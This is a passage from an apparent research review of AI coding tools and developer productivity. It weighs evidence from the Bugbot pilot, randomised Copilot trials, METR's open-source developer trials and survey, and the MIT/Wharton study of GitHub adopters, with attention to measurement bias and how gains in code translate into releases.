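The engineers had mostly started submitting their work in smaller pieces, as Jellyfish acknowledges, and had not written twice as much code. Jellyfish reports that the average pull request fell from 1,481 lines to 268, which works out to a 62% fall in lines per engineer, from roughly 16,900 to 6,400. It gives the same two averages for a later comparison between Bugbot users and other staff, so it may have reused one comparison's figures in the other. In that comparison, Bugbot users also come out about 62% lower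 in lines per engineer.

The improvements in quality are based on very few events. Bugs fell from about 49 to about 40 across 18 people, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reviewers requested changes on about 10 pull requests before and about 13 after, so the rate fell only because the total number of pull requests doubled.

A test with 18 engineers at one company can show that Bugbot works quickly and that the team changed its habits when the tool arrived. Bugbot typically responded within 12 minutes, and the number of pull requests doubled, which is too large a change to dismiss as noise. But the test had no comparison group, so its figures may include the effect of other new tools, such as the asynchronous agent that GitHub had launched less than three weeks earlier. Jellyfish also did not report whether the engineers finished more issues.

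Jellyfish's follow-up is closer to the Harvard result than the headline is. From January to March 2026, the 18 Bugbot users submitted about twice as many pull requests as 54 colleagues without it. They also got their first review sooner, because Jellyfish counts the bot's response as a review. Yet their median cycle time was 17.8 hours, against 5.5 for the others. Jellyfish thinks the extra pull requests had to wait for human reviewers. Bugbot wasn't assigned at random, so its users may also have been working on harder projects.

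### Two projections for 2031

In the November version, Chen and Stratton use their model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or nearly 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year. The difference comes from that one assumption about review.

The lower figure seems too low if AI reviewers improve, or if better agents write code that needs less correction. The higher figure depends on more than fast reviews, because a firm that finishes over four times as much software also has to decide what to build, design it, test it and deploy it over four times as fast. Any of these steps could cause the next delay.

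Woodruff worries about what managers will do with the higher figure. They could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or let an AI approve another AI's work and set a target for the time to merge. Time to approval would fall either way, and it might take months of faults in production to show which approach managers had taken. Many firms would be slow to notice. In Kerner's report, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that got past review, while 30% said it tracks how much text its AI tools process.

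## Randomised trials of code-completion assistants

Much of the expectation that AI would make software development far faster comes from one trial of GitHub Copilot in the spring of 2022. The review *Vibe Coding* reports that the trial's result, about 55% less time on a task, became the reference point for the early evidence, and that every later study of a broader group of developers found a smaller gain. Coding agents have since superseded the code completion that Copilot offered then, so these early trials are more useful for explaining the expectation than for predicting what current tools can do.

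### A small web server

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelancers through the hiring site Upwork and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot. The other 50 worked without it but could still search the internet for help. Everyone had to write a small JavaScript web server that read a request written as text and returned the right reply, such as an error when the requested file did not exist. The server didn't have to handle real network traffic.

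Participants could see the twelve tests their code had to pass, and timing ended when it passed them all. Faster freelancers earned more. Those who finished within half an hour earned $160, and those who took more than two and a half hours earned $20.

In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Four people, all without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, but the result held when the researchers excluded them. Both groups underestimated the benefit, putting it at 35% on average. The control group made its estimate after watching a one-minute video of the tool.

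The researchers worked at GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and MIT. Automatic tests left them little room to favour Copilot in the marking. However, they chose the task, a short, standard program of the kind that suits a completion tool well. They did not assess the code's quality beyond the twelve tests.

*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) cited the 55.8% figure in its economic case for Copilot and called the tool's benefit "large and growing". The consulting firm McKinsey found time savings of a similar size in a study of more than 40 of its own developers.

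### Three company trials

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines trials of Copilot among developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture gave access to randomly chosen developers and made the others wait. The manufacturer gave everyone access within about six weeks, team by team in random order. The study has since appeared in *Management Science* with the same main estimate.

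When Microsoft offered Copilot to one group of developers, only 8.5% signed up within two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but then developers in the control group began asking for access, and Microsoft ended the trial early.

Because take-up was low, Cui and colleagues used the random offer to estimate the effect on developers who took it up. Comparing users with non-users would have undone the randomisation, because the keenest developers sign up first. Suppose the online shop offers Copilot to 100 developers, only 25 use it, and the group's pull requests rise by 5% relative to the control group. If the offer changed nothing for the other 75, the 25 users must have submitted about 20% more than they otherwise would have.

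| Company | Developers analysed | Change in pull requests among users | 95% confidence interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | 6% to 46% | – |

The intervals and weights are calculated from the standard errors that Cui and colleagues report. Although the manufacturer supplied more than 60% of the developers, its trial was so short that it gets only 6% of the weight in the average. The 26% therefore mostly reflects the trial at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

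The estimate also applies only to developers who used the tool. Cui and colleagues report in their appendix that offering Copilot to developers at Microsoft and Accenture, whether or not they used it, raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7% in the months before the control groups got access, with an interval from about −2% to 12%. A manager who bought licences and let staff decide whether to use them would have seen an effect closer to 4.7%, at least until more of them took up the tool.

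The combined estimate depends on how the data are weighted and which trials are included. Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when take-up differed most between the groups, which makes an estimate from noisy data more precise. Without that weighting, the gain is 19% and not statistically significant. They also left out an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Usage records are incomplete, but the best estimate is that Copilot users submitted 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

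Researchers often register a trial in advance, which commits them to an outcome measure before they see the data. Peng (2024) registered these trials, under the title *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, only in October 2024, after they had ended. They were registered late because, as Demirer emphasised in an MIT Sloan article, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the academics analysed the data. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft.

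A standard difference-in-differences analysis of the same developers estimated a gain of only 6%, close to the 5% that Chen and Stratton estimated for assistants. The trials' estimate of 26% doesn't depend on parallel trends, but its standard error is six times as large. The two methods also average over different developers, so both estimates could be right. Demirer and colleagues later compared their own estimates for GitHub developers with the 26% estimate.

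Microsoft's results show little sign that quality fell, as the share of reviewers approving a pull request rose by about 10%. Accenture's results are less reassuring. GitHub reported 84% more successful builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) in *Research* (2024), a blog post about Copilot at Accenture, and took this as a sign of better code. Cui and colleagues found that Accenture's users attempted 92% more builds, but their success rate fell by 17%. When developers attempt many more builds, the number of successful builds can rise even if a larger share fails.

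### A larger task at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a task closer to their usual work. In June and July 2024, each engineer started from ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that recorded messages from a made-up product. This meant searching Google's code, editing several files and updating the tests. The task was complete when all the tests passed.

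The trial randomly assigned 48 engineers to use three AI features and 48 to work without them. The first feature completed code, the second adapted pasted code to its new context, and the third wrote or changed code in response to a written request. The third could do more than the 2022 version of Copilot, but none could carry out the whole task alone.

Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114, a raw difference of 16%. The researchers' preferred estimate is a 21% reduction in time, after adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and how often each person used AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the estimate narrowly misses statistical significance.

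The adjustment for developers' characteristics matters because the two groups differed somewhat. In the AI group, 44% of engineers said they coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% in the control group, and engineers who coded that much finished faster with or without AI. Chance can easily produce such an imbalance among 96 people. Without the adjustment, the estimate is 26% and statistically significant, but the smaller, adjusted estimate is probably the better guide.

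Google paid for a test of its own tools, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias in evaluating their own team's work. They also say outsiders could not have taken part because the tools were available only inside Google.

### Why the web server gave the largest gain

"56% less time" and "26% more pull requests" can't be compared directly, because the first measures time per task and the second measures output. Someone who builds a web server in 71 minutes instead of 161 takes 56% less time, so they can build 126% more servers in a day. The table converts each result to extra output in the same amount of time.

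| Trial | What the researchers measured | Estimate | Extra output in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time to write a small web server | 56% less time | +126% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Time to add a logging service | 21% less time | +27% |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests in ordinary work | 26% more pull requests | +26% |

On this scale, the gain in the company trials was about a fifth of the gain in the web-server trial, though comparing the headline percentages would suggest half. Google's trial found almost the same gain as the company trials, although it measured a single task and they covered months of work.

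Developers do much more than write code, which partly explains the smaller gain in the company trials. Suppose a payment button takes ten hours, four for coding and six for agreeing on the design, answering questions and waiting for decisions. If Copilot cuts the coding time by 56%, as it did for the freelancers, the button takes about 7.8 hours, and the developer can finish 29% more buttons in the same time. That is close to the 26% increase in the company trials.

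The web server was also an unusually easy case for Copilot. Many programmers have written one, so the model had probably learned from many examples, and the freelancers had no large existing program to understand first. Wiles and Horton point out in a 2024 paper for the Economic Innovation Group that an AI model can often do such laboratory tasks with little or no help from the worker. Participants also knew they were finished when their code passed the twelve visible tests, whereas a developer at the online shop has to decide whether the payment button is good enough, and a colleague may disagree.

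Paradis and colleagues think the participants explain more of the difference than the tools do. Upwork's freelancers probably varied more in skill than Google's engineers, and most had yearly incomes below $20,000. The tasks may also have contributed, but the trials can't separate the two explanations because they differed in both participants and task. Chance may account for some of the difference as well, since a true time saving of 30% would fall within the confidence intervals of both single-task trials.

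### Differences by experience

Less experienced developers seemed to gain more in two of the three trials. Among the freelancers, each additional year of experience reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, a result just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 39% among users with below-median tenure and by 13% among the rest. They rose by 40% among junior developers and by 7% among senior ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

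Newer developers may gain more from Copilot because it can supply commands and standard patterns that senior colleagues already know. Senior developers also tend to code less, so the tool can save them less time. At Microsoft, 82% of newer employees eventually tried Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff, and the newer employees were more likely to keep using it. Cui and colleagues counted developers as users from their first try onwards, so those who gave up on Copilot lowered the estimate for the longer-serving group.

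However, new developers aren't necessarily unproductive. When Cui and colleagues split Microsoft's developers into quarters by their earlier output, the least productive quarter gained 15%, while the next quarter gained 53%. These estimates are very noisy, but they don't support the idea that the least productive developers benefit most.

At Google, by contrast, senior engineers appeared to gain slightly more from AI, but the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.71). Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI could not yet make up for a lack of skill on a complex task, where engineers still had to understand and correct its suggestions. That seems plausible, since finding a mistake across ten unfamiliar files takes more judgement than checking a web server against twelve tests. In both single-task trials, people who coded for more hours a day also seemed to gain more from AI, though only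 the result for freelancers was statistically significant. Regular coding may therefore help people use these tools, even if people with long experience need them less.

### Where the measurements stopped

None of the three studies measured releases or finished features. Peng and colleagues timed developers until their code passed the tests, and Paradis and colleagues timed engineers until their last activity in the code editor. Neither measurement included a review by another developer. Cui and colleagues report an increase in "completed tasks" as their main result, but the tasks are pull requests. The trial registry also lists commits, builds and accepted suggestions as outcomes, but no measure of what reached customers.

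More pull requests need not lead to more releases. Cui and colleagues note that manufacturers like the one in their study typically bundle software changes into planned releases. If such a company releases new software for its machines every quarter, a 26% rise in pull requests might just put more changes into each release or leave more of them waiting for the next one.

The Microsoft data are also too noisy to show whether the extra code slowed reviews. The estimated time from submission to merge fell by 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 57% to a rise of about 43%.

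A finding that delivery didn't increase doesn't contradict these trials. If users submit 26% more pull requests and a third of that increase leads to finished work, they finish about 9% more work, which is small enough to be consistent even with Chen and Stratton's August results for agents.

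## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

The trials of code-completion assistants either timed an invented task or counted the pull requests developers submitted in their own jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed developers on real work and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The result applies to tools from the first half of 2025, and METR, which ran the trial, thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026.

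### The 2025 trial

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were, on average, about ten years old and 1.1 million lines long.

Each developer listed issues they wanted to resolve anyway, split up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each issue. Developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. Because they had defined each issue before the toss, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards, as they can when researchers measure output by counting pull requests.

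On issues randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of these issues, so the trial tested an early synchronous agent as well as chat and code completion.

Developers reported how long they worked on each issue before submitting a pull request and how long they spent on corrections after review. Because the trial counted only this time, it could not have detected the longer waits for review that Chen and Stratton found at the firms in the Harvard study, or any extra work for reviewers. Corrections after review took 15 minutes on average with AI and nine without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

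The AI group happened to get slightly harder issues, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the other group. A plain comparison of average times therefore exaggerates the slowdown, at 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with a regression:

log(*T*ᵢ) = α + β · AIᵢ + δ · log(*F*ᵢ) + εᵢ

Here *T*ᵢ is the time that issue *i* took, AIᵢ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F*ᵢ is the forecast time without AI. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which gives the 19% slowdown, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

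### Felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The measured result was a 19% increase, about 40 percentage points away from their estimate. Their estimate implies that they finished 25% more work per hour (1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25), but they finished 16% less (1 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.84). Becker and colleagues also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists money for accurate predictions. Both groups were further off than the developers, expecting AI to save nearly 40% of the time.

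Although the developers greatly overestimated how much AI helped, their forecasts were somewhat informative. Issues they expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea which issues suited AI, since it did not slow them down on those where they expected it to save at least a third of the time.

Experience may not correct this mistake, because a developer completes each issue only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. Working with AI can also be more comfortable. One participant said it "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. A developer may reasonably prefer two easy hours to 100 strenuous minutes, but a manager would be wrong to treat that preference as evidence of speed.

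### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' overconfidence in AI. Nobody had to use the tools, so a developer who noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

Another cause was that the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand. Accepted suggestions also took work. 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In recordings of 44 issues with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than when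 they worked without AI, but some of that reduction was offset by prompting, checking and waiting.

The remaining three causes were the developers' knowledge of their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, and the large amount of relevant information that nobody had written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no information about. The slowdown was larger on issues that developers rated as familiar, and one participant thought AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar issue. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single subgroup comparison, because dividing the 246 issues leaves few in each group.

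Developers also seem to have written more code with AI. For issues of the same forecast length, they wrote 47% more lines, although the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). METR researcher Kwa (2026) later looked at the ten developers who had completed issues both with and without AI, and estimated that they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per issue with AI.

If the 47% estimate is right, lines of code per hour rose by about 24% (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24) while issues finished per hour fell by 16%. A study that counted only lines would have reported a productivity gain from the same work. Some of the extra lines may have been useful tests or documentation, which would make the slowdown look worse than it was. But the developers who said AI had led them to do more on each issue slowed down less than the others, so extra work probably doesn't explain the result.

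### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers are too few to represent the profession, and METR does not claim that they do. The estimate is more precise than that number suggests because METR randomized each of 246 issues and could compare the same developer's work with and without AI. Becker and colleagues also report similar results from several other estimators and estimate that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, so one unusually slow participant does not account for the average. However, the confidence interval is somewhat wider when calculated by resampling developers as well as issues. The published interval starts at only 2%, so a little widening would be enough to include zero.

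The developers reported their own times, which might be inaccurate, but METR checked them against the screen recordings. On the same set of issues, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the developers' reports showed 24%.

It is harder to rule out that the developers were still learning to use the tools. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. But METR trained everyone in the basics and found a similar slowdown among those who had already used Cursor. Leaving out each developer's first eight issues with AI also made little difference to the result.

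The only developer who initially appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. That developer was slower with AI, and including their issues brings the estimated effect of AI for the experienced group to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show how much practice matters, and METR accepts that far more experience might produce a speed-up.

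METR largely agrees with its critics about the choice of projects. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large gains from AI on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. AI might slow down the engineer who wrote the online shop's payment system but save time for a new colleague working on the same code. The participants described their issues as normal work, but on the small side. Small, clearly defined issues should suit AI, but also an expert who already knows which line to change, so it is unclear which way this biased the result.

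Becker and colleagues also considered whether heavy AI users had stayed away because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Nobody gave that reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they were unlikely to join another such study. The loss of heavy AI users became the main problem in the next trial.

### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It published the results on 24 February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects. They contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. As before, developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

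| Developers | Period | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Change in tasks finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | −16% |
| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | +22% |
| 47 new participants | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | +4% |

The last column is calculated from the change in time. Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speed-up. But the shift from 19% slower to 18% faster is about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which is more than chance would usually produce. Part of the shift could come from which developers returned. If AI had slowed the six who didn't return the most in the first trial, the other ten would have looked faster even with the same tools.

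METR called the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because developers were avoiding work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

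METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made doing tedious work by hand less attractive. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and lower pay contributed. Since both changed between the trials, the data cannot show how much each mattered.

### How missing tasks hide a speed-up

Suppose a developer at the online shop has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI shortens eight of them by 10%, to 3.6 hours each. The other two are routine, and AI cuts them to one hour each.

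| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 30.8 | 23% |
| The eight that the developer submits | 32 | 28.8 | 10% |

If the developer holds back the two routine tasks, the trial will measure a saving of about 10%, although the true saving is 23%. The coin toss still works, but it can only compare the tasks that the developer submits. If a colleague who also has ten four-hour tasks would save half the time on each but refuses to take part, the true saving across both people is about 37%, and the trial still measures 10%.

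This bias depends on developers being at least roughly right about where AI helps most. They were in the first trial, despite their overconfidence. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), suggests they were in the follow-up too. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. METR therefore has good reason to treat its estimates as a probable lower bound, but nobody knows how large the gains on the missing tasks would have been. METR notes that only a minority of tasks and developers seem to be missing, which limits the bias.

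Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If participants gave up on the longest of these tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would further understate AI's benefit.

### Timing several agents at once

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. A developer might start an agent on a payment button at ten o'clock, work on refunds until eleven and then spend ten minutes checking the button. Recording 70 minutes for the button would include the hour spent on refunds, but recording ten would suggest that the button took almost no time. METR judged this problem less serious than the missing tasks.

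It could still matter a lot for the heaviest users. In a separate analysis that February, METR (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven members of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each successful piece of work, and METR divided this estimate by the time staff spent working with the agent. Time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person with the largest saving averaged more than two agents at once, while the other six mostly ran one at a time.

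These figures cover only work people chose to give to an agent, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In a small sample from one person, nearly half of the estimated time went into work the person would not have done without AI. But the transcripts point to a weakness in both trials, which timed one task at a time and so could miss some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

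Based on conversations with participants, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The conversations are weak evidence too, because developers in the earlier trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. Developers' refusals to work without AI are somewhat better evidence, since they were giving up paid work to keep using it, though some may have been avoiding tedium rather than slower work. The estimate for returning developers also moved towards a speed-up, despite the missing tasks. Together, the refusals and this estimate support METR's conclusion better than either would alone.

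### The 2026 survey

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported completing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced with AI, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. In a version of the question that covered several dates, the medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

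METR asked about value as well as speed because people change what they work on when some of it takes less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. AI halves the time each pull request takes, so the engineer writes eight in the same four hours. With AI, the original four documents and four pull requests would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Without AI, the four documents and eight pull requests would have taken 12 hours instead of eight, so the gain on that work is 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value is between 33% and 50%, depending on how useful the extra pull requests are.

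The gap can be much wider when a large but unimportant job takes very little time with AI. METR calls such a job a "Cadillac task". An engineer at the online shop might build an elaborate dashboard in an afternoon instead of a month, and truthfully report saving an enormous amount of time, without giving customers anything new.

METR doubts the survey's larger numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

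The 40-point gap from the first trial is another reason to doubt the survey's answers, but it cannot be used to correct them, because the survey covered different people using better tools and asked most of them about value. The answers for March 2025 are still a useful comparison, because respondents remembered a gain in value of about 30% at a time when the trial's developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster.

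### Experiments in which everyone has AI

METR has since studied the question in other ways. In July, Kwa wrote that developers' preference for using AI had ruled out a randomised trial. METR examined internal evidence from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors, so outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning.

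METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoided the problem of refusals by giving every participant AI. It randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the newer model's gain over the older one on a single research task. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped compared with no AI.

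## The MIT and Wharton study of GitHub developers

Demirer and colleagues, economists at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, measured every stage from lines of code to releases. METR had timed individual issues and the company trials had counted pull requests, so neither could show whether developers who wrote more code also published more software. Developers who started using synchronous agents changed 741% more lines of code and submitted 65% more pull requests, but their releases rose by only 20%. The effects of all the tools in the study add up to increases of about 180% in commits, 50% in the number of projects a developer works on and 30% in releases.

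The paper came out on 27 May 2026. MIT Sloan's 2 September article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, still gives the same combined figures.

### Finding the adopters

The researchers combined public GitHub histories with confidential records from Microsoft that show when people subscribed to Copilot or first used its agent. They looked for traces of other companies' tools in public projects. Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer counted as an adopter from the day they first saved a change to one. Codex puts its work on branches whose names begin with "codex/", and GitHub's asynchronous agent submits pull requests from its own account.

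The study covers 14,026 people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only code completion, and about 121,000 adoptions of agents between February and December 2025. Someone who adopted two agents counts twice. The study includes only people who had made commits at least 11 weeks before adopting, which excludes accounts that people opened just to try a tool.

These dates are approximate. A developer might use Claude Code for two months before adding a CLAUDE.md file, and the "before" period would include two months of AI use. Errors like that make the estimated gain too small.

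### A comparison with the year before

Suppose a developer at the online shop also maintains an open-source payment library and adopts Claude Code on 10 June 2025. The researchers would pair this person with someone who submitted a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. They would then compare each person's later output with their own average over those 11 weeks. If the adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9 (a 125% rise) and the other developer goes from 4 to 4.4 (a 10% rise), the estimated effect is 115 percentage points. The main results average this difference over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because developers experiment heavily with a new tool in the first few weeks.

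Using the previous year for comparison keeps out secret AI users. It also avoids comparing adopters with developers who still hadn't taken up an agent in 2025, who may be less active in general. But the method cannot remove the effects of anything that influenced all developers in 2025 but not in 2024. If better chatbots made everyone faster that autumn, the estimated effect of agents would include that improvement.

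### Results by tool and stage

| Change after adoption | Code completion | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on in a week | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

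People who adopt asynchronous agents usually use synchronous ones too, so Demirer and colleagues split these users' work between the two types. They attribute everything in agent-submitted pull requests to asynchronous agents and the rest to synchronous ones.

For each type of tool, the gain in lines is many times the gain in projects or releases. The researchers explain this with a production model that has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and in which people still have to do part of the work at every later stage. Unreviewed code is probably not the main reason the gain shrinks between commits and releases. The researchers collected commits only from each project's main branch, so most of the code behind the 109% had already been merged.

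The sums in the last column add the code completion gains of 2022 subscribers to the agent gains of 2025 adopters, so they don't describe any one group the researchers observed. They may understate the total, because the agent gains are percentages of what people produced just before adopting agents, when many already benefited from code completion. If all of them had gained 36% from code completion, the total increase in commits would be about 230% (1.36 × 2.43 ≈ 3.30). The total for releases would hardly change, at 33%.

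### Why there are two figures for releases

The 20% figure is the effect of synchronous agents alone, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 25%. The 30% figure adds the 10% effect of code completion. There is no separate figure for asynchronous agents, which do not publish releases themselves.

In the often-quoted comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases, the commit figure therefore covers three generations of tools and the release figure only two. Counting only code completion and synchronous agents for both gives 145% more commits and 30% more releases, which raises the pass-through from 17% to 21%. The 20% figure may still include some of the effect of asynchronous agents, which made up nearly three-quarters of the adoptions behind it.

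Press reports have used both figures. Quartz (2026) compared 741% more lines of code with 20% more releases and attributed both to "the latest AI coding tools". IT Brew correctly specified synchronous agents. MIT Sloan's pairing of 180% and 30% is also correct, as long as readers know it refers to the combined tools.

The 20% average also covers large differences between products. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, 38% among adopters of GitHub's asynchronous agent, and about 1% among users of GitHub's synchronous agent. Codex users changed 793% more lines and submitted 62% more pull requests, but their releases did not change. Demirer and colleagues caution that such differences may reflect who chose each tool. Claude Code ran mainly from a command line, which probably attracted more expert programmers.

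### How the study counts releases

Unlike Chen and Stratton, the researchers counted releases, but they credited them to developers in an unusual way. Each week, they took the projects a developer had committed to in the previous 12 weeks and counted how many published a release. If the shop's developer corrects one line in a popular library and its maintainers publish a new version a month later, the developer gets credit for the release.

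The count can therefore rise without any project publishing more often. Adopters of synchronous agents worked on about 26% more projects a week. If those extra projects published at the usual rate, they alone could produce a 20% rise in releases. The two estimates come from different samples, so they do not prove that this happened, but the rise may partly reflect people contributing to more projects that were already publishing. The count can also miss gains, because a project that publishes twice in one week still counts once.

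The release estimate also covers far fewer people. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the researchers dropped everyone without a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, leaving about 12% of the agent adoptions. The estimate therefore excludes anyone who published a first program because an agent made it possible.

### Large percentages from small numbers

All these figures are averages of each person's percentage change. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two developers. One goes from one commit a week to two, a gain of 100%, and the other goes from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%. The average gain is 55%, but total commits rise only from 101 to 112, or 11%.

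The paper's appendix sorts adopters into tenths by how much they had produced before, separately for each measure.

| Effect of synchronous agents | Least active tenth | Fifth tenth | Most active tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +13,109% | +220% | −3% |
| Commits | +1,285% | +91% | +12% |
| Pull requests | +262% | +86% | +9% |
| Releases | +59% | +35% | −1% |

The most active tenth produces a large share of the code, so total output must have risen much less than the headline percentages. For someone deciding whether to buy agents for a team of full-time programmers, the right-hand column is probably more relevant than the average. That column may understate the gains, though, because the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of differences at each end, and the largest absolute gains tend to come from the busiest people. In a separate analysis of each developer's percentage change,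 the busiest quarter, who had averaged 21 commits a week, made 62% more commits.

The figure for lines is especially sensitive to extreme values. Leaving out the top and bottom tenths lowers it from 741% to between 400% and 459%, depending on the weighting, while the estimate for commits stays close to 109%. Adopters had already been changing about 26,000 lines a week on average, far more than anyone types, so the counts must include much generated or copied material.

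### Did the tools cause the gains?

Developers were not randomly assigned these tools. A developer may well try an agent because a big project is about to start, and would have written more code that month anyway. Adopters and the developers they were matched with had followed similar trends before adoption, but a burst of work could still have begun on the day of adoption.

To see how large such bursts are, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and its users leave a distinctive file in their projects, much as Claude Code users do. Both groups became far more active at first, but most of the increase soon disappeared. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were 14% higher for GitHub Pro users, a difference that is not statistically significant, and 23% higher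 for Docker users.

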